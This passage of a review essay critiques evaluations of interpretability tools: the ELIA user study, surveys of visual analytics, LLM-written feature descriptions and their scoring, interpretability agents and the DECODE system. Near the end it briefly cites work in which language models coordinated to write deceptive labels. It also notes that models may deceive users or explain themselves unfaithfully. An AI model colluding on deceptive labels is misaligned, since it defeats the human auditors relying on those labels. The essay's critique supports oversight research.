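*Simplifying Outcomes of Language Model Component Analyses with ELIA* (Eidt and Feldhus, 2026) reports much more encouraging results for a web program designed for non-specialists. ELIA analyses OLMo-2, a language model with 7 billion weights, and has three pages. One shows a heat map of how the words in a prompt affect the words in the answer. Another places the prompt in a three-dimensional projection, near other prompts that set similar tasks. The third shows a graph of features, similar to Anthropic's attribution graphs. A second AI model writes an explanation of each display.

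Eidt and Feldhus tested the program with 18 undergraduates in computer science, most of whom had little or moderate experience of language models. In about an hour, each student used all three pages, rated them, and answered three multiple-choice questions per page. On average, novices answered 95% of the questions correctly, students with moderate experience 98%, and experts 100%. The correlation between experience and score was 0.30 and not statistically significant (p = 0.23). Eidt and Feldhus conclude that the program made comprehension easier across experience levels, and they report a clear preference for interactive displays over static ones.

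Novices scored 0.95 on nine questions, which means they got less than half a question wrong on average. The questions may have been hard and the program may have explained the model very well, or the questions may have been easy. If they were easy, students with printed screenshots would also have scored close to 1.00, and the test could not have detected any benefit of interaction. Nobody answered the questions with screenshots or without a display, so we can't tell from the scores which explanation is right.

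The ceiling on scores also hides differences between the students, because an expert who understood far more than a novice could still score no higher than 1.00. The small gap between the groups is therefore weak evidence that the program brought novices nearly to the experts' level.

The lack of a significant correlation is also weak evidence, because the sample was small. With 18 people, a correlation has to reach about 0.47 to be significant at the 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.30, a study of this size would miss it more than three times out of four. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.2 to 0.7, so the data are compatible with experience making no difference or a large one.

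Students praised the projection and a tool for exploring part of the feature graph, but they found the heat map confusing. On a scale from 1 to 5, the median rating was 5 for the clarity of the projection and 3 for the ease of using the heat map. Eidt and Feldhus interpret these responses as a preference for interactive displays over "abstract, static visuals like heatmaps", but elsewhere in the paper they describe ELIA's own heat map as interactive, which weakens that interpretation.

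The students were thus comparing three different analyses, not two versions of the same one. They may have liked the projection because nearby points are an easy metaphor for similar tasks, and a printed projection would have had the same advantage. The main feature graph was also interactive, but it still often overwhelmed them with information.

It is also hard to separate the effect of the displays from the effect of the help that came with them. The students could read the generated explanations and often relied on the person running the session for context. The displays, the explanations or the personal help could have produced the correct answers. The study supports a narrower claim that is still useful to designers: with written explanations and some personal help, computer science students can answer basic questions about three technical analyses after about an hour.

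Researchers could strengthen the study by giving half the students screenshots and the other half the interactive tool, with the same written explanations for both groups and help for neither. They could then test the students on something neither version shows, such as which word the model will rate most likely after a feature is switched off. The high ratings in ConceptViz's user study have similar limits.

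### How researchers usually evaluate systems

Most visual analytics systems for deep networks have less evidence from users than ELIA does. *State of the Art of Visual Analytics for eXplainable Deep Learning* (La Rosa, Blasilli and colleagues, 2023) covers 67 systems that help people explain a network's behaviour, and excludes static visualisations. The table lists how designers evaluated these systems, some of which appear in more than one row.

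| Evaluation | What happens | Systems |
|---|---|---|
| Usage scenario | The designers work through an example themselves | 31 |
| Case study | Experts use the system, and the paper reports what they found | 24 |
| User study with feedback | Participants solve tasks and comment on the system | 16 |
| Case study with feedback | Participants work on a specific case and comment on the system | 11 |
| Quantitative user study | Participants use the system, and the paper reports numerical results | 5 |

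Of the 67 systems, 24 were evaluated only through a usage scenario. La Rosa and colleagues count questionnaires as quantitative studies, so even a quantitative study may not have measured understanding. They nonetheless call the advantages of these systems "undeniable" and say that they help experts design, understand and correct networks. This claim is much stronger than their table supports. They do recommend involving users more often, particularly experts in deep learning and people who use networks in other fields.

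Most of the systems are for people who already know a lot about deep learning. La Rosa and colleagues found that 27 were for people who design new kinds of networks, 30 for people who train existing kinds for new purposes, and 10 for users with little or no knowledge of deep learning. None of the systems for this last group displays what single units or layers have learned. Results from students or online workers may therefore be weak evidence about the intended users of most of these systems.

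In 37 of the 67 systems, users can change only the view, which is the weakest kind of interaction for learning about causes. Another 20 let users change the input, and 10 let them change the model. An average effect of "interaction" across such different systems would be hard to interpret, even if every experiment had been perfect. Other researchers would struggle to run the missing experiments, because only 23 of the 67 papers came with public source code.

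Subramonyam and Hullman (2023), in *Are We Closing the Loop Yet?*, asked whether the evidence in such papers supports their claims. They collected 414 papers on visualisation for machine learning, found 76 that met their criteria and read 52 of those closely, spending two to three hours on each. Seven of the systems in the sample are for decision trees and related models rather than deep networks. The sample overlaps with La Rosa and colleagues' sample; both include LSTMVis, for example.

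All 52 papers contained some form of case study, and about two thirds also reported users' opinions. Only eight measured how well users performed. Subramonyam and Hullman also traced what happened after somebody had an insight:

- 42 papers described an action that an insight could lead to, such as removing a layer or correcting labels.
- 27 described an action that somebody actually carried out.
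- 19 described or measured its effect on the model or its training.

These numbers are more worrying because Subramonyam and Hullman included only systems meant to let people change some part of machine learning, and one would expect to see the effects of those changes. But they excluded papers that focused on users' trust and understanding, so the count of eight shouldn't be taken as a measure of how rare user experiments are in research on explanations generally.

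The evidence comes from small groups of people who were often close to the projects. In half the papers, researchers consulted machine-learning experts when planning the system, and in only five did they consult experts in the field where people would use the model. These early studies involved between 2 and 20 people, and in three papers the experts were the authors. In several cases, the same experts who had helped design a system later judged it. Their judgments may well have been right, but they already knew what the system was supposed to reveal and had helped choose how it would reveal it.

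Subramonyam and Hullman identify several claims that went beyond this evidence. Many papers set out to improve models but never measured an improvement. Others generalised from one to three successful examples to the value of human knowledge in machine learning. One presented its tool as suitable for somebody "not conversant with complex modeling techniques", although using it required interpreting residuals and parameter weights. Papers also often used familiar datasets such as MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, to show that a new system could reveal patterns researchers already knew about, but a system can pass this test because its designers knew which patterns to look for.

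### What case studies can support

Defenders of case studies can reply that experiments with novices test the wrong thing. An expert might spend weeks learning a system and use it on a network that only she understands. Most research groups couldn't recruit 64 such experts per version, and a quiz with known answers can't measure whether she found something nobody expected. La Rosa and colleagues agree that the right method depends on the research question. Subramonyam and Hullman also accept case studies as a way to explore new designs and report the lessons, and object only when researchers draw general conclusions from them.

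This defence works well for claims about what is possible. If an expert uses a system to find an unknown fault, corrects it and gets better results on new data, that one case proves the system can be used this way. Case studies can also show where experts get stuck, which views they ignore and what they want to do but can't. Designers need this information before planning a sensible experiment.

A case study can't show that the system helps most users, or that the expert would have missed the fault without it. The developer found the connection with lawns by selecting dots in a scatter plot, but she might have found it just as quickly by opening a folder of the 60 mistakes. Static pictures have success stories too, such as Zeiler and Fergus's improved classifier, so these stories don't establish which kind of display works better, or for whom.

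Some of these gaps take little effort to narrow. A designer could ask the expert to spend an hour with her usual tools and write down what she finds before she opens the new system. This wouldn't be a fair comparison, because she would already have worked for an hour when she started using the new system, but it would show which findings she could make without it.

Subramonyam and Hullman recommend that researchers report how long users took to learn a system, where they became confused, and how the model performed before and after a change. They also want to know how much searching it took to find the examples that appear in a paper. The LSTMVis paper was unusual in saying that its designers explored many possible analyses before choosing which to present. If experts found something useful in three sessions out of three, other people have a good reason to try the system, but if it was three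 out of fifty, a reader who tries it for an afternoon will probably find nothing.

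## Whether language models can replace the human analyst

An expert may need fifty sessions with a visual analytics system to find three useful things, and a language model could run that many overnight. Researchers already have language models do most of the work of describing what a network's features respond to. Language models also do much of the checking, which makes it harder to establish how good the descriptions are.

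### More features than anyone can read

Researchers turned to automation because sparse autoencoders produce too many features for people to inspect. They train a separate autoencoder for each layer, often in several sizes. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024) point out in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* that labelling the public autoencoders for just two small Google models would require tens of millions of descriptions. At a minute each, ten million descriptions would take one person about 80 years of 40-hour weeks. Dohyun Kim and colleagues, who built DECODE, note that studies typically check only around a hundred features by hand.

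The usual method comes from Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, who applied it to single units before autoencoders became popular. They used GPT-4 to describe 307,200 units of the much smaller GPT-2. The method has three steps:

1. A program finds activating examples for a unit and records its activation on every token.
2. An explainer reads the examples with their activations and writes a short description.
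3. A scorer, which is also a language model, reads the description and predicts the unit's activation on each token of some test snippets. The score is the correlation between the predictions and the real activations.

For example, suppose the real activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 2, and the scorer predicts 0, 0, 8, 0 and 0. The correlation is 0.94, even though the description missed one of the two tokens where the unit was active.

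OpenAI, which published the work, says in a summary with the same title that the vast majority of the descriptions scored poorly. More than 1,000 units had a description that scored at least 0.8, but people still wrote better descriptions than GPT-4. Scores rose when GPT-4 had to generate possible counterexamples and revise its description using the unit's activations on them.

Paulo and colleagues adapted the method to autoencoder features. They ran 10 million tokens of web text through a model and gave the explainer snippets of 32 tokens with the active tokens marked. An explainer given only the strongest examples tends to write a precise description that doesn't fit the weaker ones, while examples of every strength can lead to a description too broad to be useful. One of their labels covers most nouns, since it includes proper and common nouns for "people, places, ideas, or concepts".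 In one autoencoder with about 131,000 features per layer, 15% of the features were never active on the 10 million tokens, so the explainer had no snippets from which to describe them.

Predicting an activation for every token takes a lot of compute, so they also introduced scores that need less. The table shows how these scores apply to a feature that an explainer has linked to the tight end, a position in American football.

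| Score | What the program or scorer does | What a good description achieves |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation (the original) | Predicts the activation on every token | High values on "tight end", zero elsewhere |
| Detection | Picks the snippets on which the feature is active | Picks a sentence about a tight end, not one about Tolkien's names for months |
| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked words are the active ones | Accepts "tight end" and rejects "about" |
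| Surprisal | Measures how much the description helps a model predict the snippet | Helps with the football sentence more than with others |
| Embedding | Compares vectors for the description and the snippet | Puts the football sentence closer |
| Intervention | Compares the description with text written while a program changes the feature | Fits that text better than ordinary text |

Only the intervention score tests how a feature affects the output. This matters because Paulo and colleagues found a feature that makes the model write words about reputation but has no simple description in terms of its inputs.

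### When language models grade language models

Critics object that this procedure is circular. Language models both write and grade the descriptions, and nobody has a list of correct descriptions to check them against. Dohyun Kim and colleagues call this a self-referential loop.

The evaluation isn't entirely circular, however, because the right answers in a detection test come from the feature's recorded activations, which neither the explainer nor the scorer can change. If an explainer described the apostrophe feature as responding to Korean text, the description would fail however lenient the scorer was. The circularity objection is stronger when a language model only rates how good a description sounds. It also applies when the explainer and scorer interpret a phrase in the same unusual way. If both took "formal tone" to include contracts but not academic prose, the label would score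 well and still mislead a human reader.

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) checked the GPT-4 descriptions with a separate test in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*. They sampled 300 of the roughly 1,700 units whose descriptions had scored at least 0.8. For each unit, GPT-3.5 generated words and phrases that fitted the description, and a program searched a large corpus for other text that activated the unit. The researchers checked the resulting sentences by hand.

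On average, only 64% of the phrases that fitted a unit's description activated the unit (the precision), and the description covered only 50% of the phrases that activated it (the recall). The F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two, is 0.56. One unit that GPT-4 had linked to days of the week was active on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday". Huang and colleagues also swapped units' activations between prompts and found no evidence that the units played the causal role their descriptions suggested.

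The F1 scores had a correlation of −0.1 with GPT-4's own scores, possibly because every unit in the sample had a GPT-4 score between 0.8 and 1. Correlations within such a narrow range are often weak. The F1 of 0.56 is more worrying than the low correlation.

Huang and colleagues trace the problem to the test snippets. GPT-4's score was based on ten snippets, five with the strongest activations and five chosen at random. Suppose a unit responds only to "2000" but its description says "2000 and 2001". The mistake can show up only if a random snippet contains "2001". If one snippet in 1,000 does, the chance that at least one of the five will is about 0.5%. A person grading the same ten snippets would miss the mistake too, so replacing the language model wouldn't solve this problem, but choosing harder test cases might.

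### Agents that run experiments

An agent is a language model that can use tools, read the results and choose its next step. It can therefore write its own test cases, the part of the reasoning loop that a one-shot explainer lacks.

*Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (Marin-Llobet and Ferrando, 2026) describes a system that starts with one or more candidate descriptions of a feature. For each description, it writes 12 prompts that should activate the feature and 12 similar ones that shouldn't, then runs them all through the model. It ranks the descriptions on seven measures and revises them where they do badly. One feature's first description was about knowledge and understanding in technology and troubleshooting. The revised version added that the text was informal French. For another feature, no single description ranked best, so the system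 reported that the feature seemed to respond to several unrelated things.

They report that a revised description ranked first for 64% of features with GPT-4o mini, 79% with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 83% with Claude 4 Sonnet, which was tested on only 60 features. But each original was compared with revisions from up to four rounds. If all five descriptions were equally good, a revised one would rank first 80% of the time by chance. That baseline is approximate because revisions of the same description resemble one another, but the percentages provide little evidence that revision usually helps. Comparing the first description directly with the last would be more informative. Four of the seven measures also depend on a language model's answers, although two use only the feature's measured activations.

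In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) gave an agent that used Claude Opus 4.1 the harder job of working out what attention heads and other parts of a model do in six tasks. Human researchers had already identified these parts and explained their roles. In each round, the agent read the latest results, listed three to five hypotheses and requested new experiments, such as activation patching. It averaged 14.2 tool calls per part. GPT-5 then judged whether its explanations matched the published ones.

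The agent did reasonably well, but no better overall than a single call to the same model with a fixed set of results. Haklay and colleagues give several reasons to distrust the comparison itself:

- **Memory.** One task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". When they asked Claude about this task without any experiments, it listed the relevant heads by number and described their roles, so it had probably learned the published answer in training. Memory doesn't explain everything, since its explanations got much worse when the researchers replaced more than 70% of the experimental results with noise.
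- **Faulty answers.** A published study describes one head as attending to the previous token. In 150 new texts, that token got the most attention only 42% of the time. An agent that rejected the label would lose marks for being right.
- **Process.** The agent tried its hypotheses on new kinds of sentence, for instance with companies in place of people. A score for the final answer gives no credit for this.

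They also propose a test that needs no human answers and no judge. If two attention heads do the same job, swapping their weights should barely change the model's predictions. A program can measure this change for every pair and use the silhouette score to check whether the heads an analyst grouped together are interchangeable. On the task with Mary and John, random groups scored −0.28, the agent's groups averaged 0.03, the single call's averaged −0.08 and the human researchers' scored 0.21. Across the five tasks they tested this way, the human groups scored at least as high as either system's average, though the best individual runs sometimes beat them. The test checks only the grouping, so a correct group could still have a wrong description.

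This is fairly good evidence that people were still ahead on these tasks. But Claude Opus 4.1 dates from 2025, and newer models may gain more from running their own experiments.

### Explanation through conversation

The systems above try to do the analyst's work. In *Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability*, Been Kim, Hewitt and colleagues (2025) instead want a language model to help people understand the model itself. They call this agentic interpretability. The model takes the initiative in a multi-turn conversation, tracks what the user knows and where she is confused, and adapts its explanations to help her better understand how it behaves. One of their hypothetical examples is a chess program that works out what a strong player already understands and sets puzzles to teach her an idea no human has had.

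Been Kim and colleagues suggest testing explanations that a model gives in conversation by checking whether the user can predict what the model will do with new inputs. They also admit that models often can't correctly explain their own behaviour. *Interpreting Agentic Systems* (2026) adds that a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation behind an answer, and that the result is hard to reproduce because it depends on the path of the conversation. Kim and colleagues propose that the model write a summary at the end for other people to criticise. Those readers would still need evidence from outside the conversation to know whether its conclusion was true.

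They say methods that inspect a model's internals may be a better choice if the model might deceive its user. They also describe a combined approach, in which researchers ablate or amplify parts of the model while asking it to explain the effects. A false explanation could then contradict the researchers' measurements.

Conversation alone doesn't meet the three earlier conditions for visual analytics. It can involve plenty of human judgement, but it requires neither a display nor computation on the model's activations. The version with ablations would qualify if researchers could see the activations on a display and use it to choose their next intervention.

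Broader accounts of visual analytics leave more room for language models. In the framework by Monadjemi and colleagues, people and programs are both agents that can observe and change the data, the display and the settings, and either can act first. A language model that recolours a scatter plot and points out a cluster would therefore be taking part in visual analytics. Worring, Zahálka and colleagues (2026), in *Multimedia and Visual Analytics in the Agentic Era*, propose agents that know about visual analytics and mediate between a user and other AI models. They expect the user to move partly from acting to monitoring. Daniel Keim, who helped define the field, is a co-author, so at least one of its founders seems to accept that an analysis using language models can still be visual analytics. In both accounts, the user still has something to look at besides the model's text.

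### Three experts and 16,384 features

DECODE is a visual analytics system for checking machine-written descriptions. Dohyun Kim and colleagues applied it to one autoencoder with 16,384 features, trained on layer 31 of Gemma 2 9B. Three language models (Llama 3.1 70B, GPT-4o mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite) each described every feature. Each description received detection, fuzzing and embedding scores. Llama produced the detection and fuzzing scores, including those for its own descriptions.

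An expert uses the system in three stages:

1. She compares pairs of features with similar directions. If two features divide one concept arbitrarily, she labels them "incoherent splitting".
2. She reads a feature's activating examples and decides whether the descriptions fit. If they do, she labels the feature "well-explained".
3. If they don't, she decides why. The descriptions may have missed a pattern in the spelling or form of the words ("missed syntax") or in the topic or tone ("missed context"). Or the examples may have nothing in common ("noisy activation").

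In each stage, a classifier learns from the analyst's labels and then labels the features she hasn't seen. The program chooses which examples to show her, starting with typical ones and moving on to those that are hard for the classifier.

Three researchers with interpretability experience tried it. After a 30-minute tutorial, they worked for 127, 112 and 132 minutes and assigned 138, 167 and 168 labels by hand. These labels determined the final category of only 85 to 106 features per expert, less than 1% of the total, and the classifier categorized the rest.

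To evaluate the labels, Dohyun Kim and colleagues made a reference set of the 233 features that at least one expert had put in a final category by hand. They measured the labels' agreement with this set by macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for the five categories, which gives rare categories the same weight as common ones. Suppose 90 of 100 features are well-explained and 10 are noisy. Labeling them all well-explained would be right 90% of the time, but the F1 would be 0.95 for the first category and 0 for the second, so the macro-F1 would be only 0.47.

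| Source of the labels | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Thresholds on the automatic scores | 0.36 |
| One expert, including the classifier's labels | 0.37 to 0.41 |
| Two experts combined | 0.50 to 0.54 |
| Three experts combined | 0.62 |
| One expert's manual labels only | 0.60 to 0.65 |
| The classifier's labels only | 0.23 to 0.29 |

Three experts together did much better than one, mainly because they inspected more features by hand, not because a group judged better. Every feature in the reference set has a manual label from at least one expert, so combining all three replaces all of the classifier's labels. Across the three sessions, this replacement corrected 158 more labels than it spoiled. Majority voting applied only to the 33 features that several experts had labelled, and it added a net gain of 9. Each expert's manual labels had already scored about 0.62 on the features she had inspected.

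One of the paper's authors made the reference set with help from a language model, Claude Opus 4.8, so it isn't ground truth. The author and the model each judged the features independently, without seeing the experts' labels, and the author then read the model's reasons before choosing the final labels. This took about eight hours. The scores therefore measure agreement with one person who had more time and whose final choices the model may have influenced. The set is also small, with only 16 features for missed syntax and 11 for missed context. Those 27 features determine two fifths of the macro-F1, so the gap between 0.36 and 0.41 could depend on a handful of labels. The classifier may also do better on other features, because the program was designed to pick difficult ones.

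The experts' clearest advantage was in recognising noise. The thresholds identified only 10% of the noisy features and labelled 58% of them as well-explained, while the experts caught 67% to 87% in their sessions. The thresholds did find more of the features that were well-explained or incoherently split. The comparison supports the claim that someone or something has to look at the examples, but it doesn't establish that a person has to do it, because it doesn't include a language model that reads the examples and assigns the categories itself.

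### A missing word and a misleading summary

One fault in the study showed up only when an expert compared two features. Feature 13143 was active on words beginning with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", and its description seemed accurate. Feature 13256 was active on "state", and its description was accurate. Seeing the two lists of examples together, the expert noticed that the first feature covered the "sta" words except "state". Anyone who used feature 13143 to find every word beginning with "sta" would miss a very common one.

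A detection test would probably miss this, just as GPT-4's score missed "2001", because few random snippets contain the missing word. But the discovery doesn't depend on a special human ability. A program picked the pair because the two directions were similar, and a language model could also compare the lists if asked. The example is therefore stronger evidence that comparing features is useful than that people should do the comparing.

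Another case shows how automation can make human checking worse. DECODE groups similar phrases from the three descriptions and displays a short summary of each group. One expert read these summaries before the examples. For feature 10361, the summary was "missing". The expert looked for that idea in the examples, found few matches and decided the descriptions were wrong. In the next stage, the expert reversed the decision after noticing phrases such as "citation omitted", which express the same idea in other words. The same thing happened with two more features.

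Dohyun Kim and colleagues call this anchoring, or relying too heavily on the first information one receives. The summary for feature 10361 was roughly right, but the expert took it literally and stopped looking for anything broader. The other two experts formed their own ideas from the examples first and had no such reversals. With only three people, personal differences could explain the different outcomes, but hiding the summaries until the expert has written down a guess would take little effort.

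The summaries could also be useful. For feature 582, another expert saw no pattern in the examples and borrowed the idea "careful examination of records" from a summary. The expert treated it as a hypothesis, went back to the examples, found several that didn't fit, and rejected the descriptions.

### How much to hand over

One position is that language models can replace the human analyst. *Agentic-imodels* (2026) comes close to this, though it deals with models of tabular data rather than deep networks. It measures how interpretable a fitted model is by whether a language model can answer questions about it, using 200 tests and no human evaluation. In one kind of test, the language model reads a printed version of the fitted model and predicts its output for a given input. Testing explanations on a program makes sense if only other programs will use them.

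The position is also reasonable where mistakes do little harm. An analyst who searches for features about plants can tolerate some wrong labels, because she will read the examples before believing the labels. The position is much weaker when a person has to decide whether a model is safe to release. Explainers and scorers may share blind spots, and Dohyun Kim and colleagues cite work in which language models coordinated to write deceptive labels. Removing people from the analysis also conflicts with the aim of helping people understand the model, which is the aim of Been Kim and colleagues.

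A second option is for people to audit samples, which works well for estimating how often the labels are wrong. If an auditor checks 100 random labels and finds no mistakes, she can be about 95% confident that the error rate is below 3%, which would still allow up to about 490 wrong labels among 16,384. But the estimate depends on how strict she is, and the DECODE experts disagreed mainly about the boundary between "well-explained" and "noisy".

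Random samples are bad at finding rare faults. The experts' final counts of incoherently split features were between 18 and 57, so a random sample of 100 would contain fewer than one on average. An auditor who read features one at a time would miss any that did appear. She needs a random sample to estimate the error rate and a separate list of suspicious pairs chosen by a program. The evidence from DECODE suggests that she shouldn't label a hundred difficult features and let a classifier extend her judgement to thousands of others.

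The third position is that the human directs the inquiry while programs do much of the work. Current agents mostly work this way. Marin-Llobet and Ferrando's system needs a request and labelled groups of prompts before it can search for features. Haklay and colleagues gave their agent the task, the prompts and the list of parts to explain. This division of work may not last, since OpenAI hopes that models will eventually form and test general hypotheses as a researcher would.

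Even a perfect agent couldn't decide by itself which questions are worth asking. The developer whose network mistakes dogs for tennis balls may care about lawns because her customers photograph their dogs outdoors, and she may ignore a larger error that never affects them. An agent could learn this only from her or someone else who knew the customers. But she may also settle on the wrong explanation, as people did with age and race in the experiments by Liu, Lai and Tan. An agent that tests rival explanations could help, provided she sees the raw examples before its conclusions.

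The third position seems the most convincing for finding faults in networks, with sampled audits of the labels that nobody will read individually. The evidence for it is still indirect, because none of these studies planted known faults in a network and compared an agent alone, an agent with a human auditor, and a person directing an agent. DECODE comes closest, but its automatic baseline was a set of thresholds.
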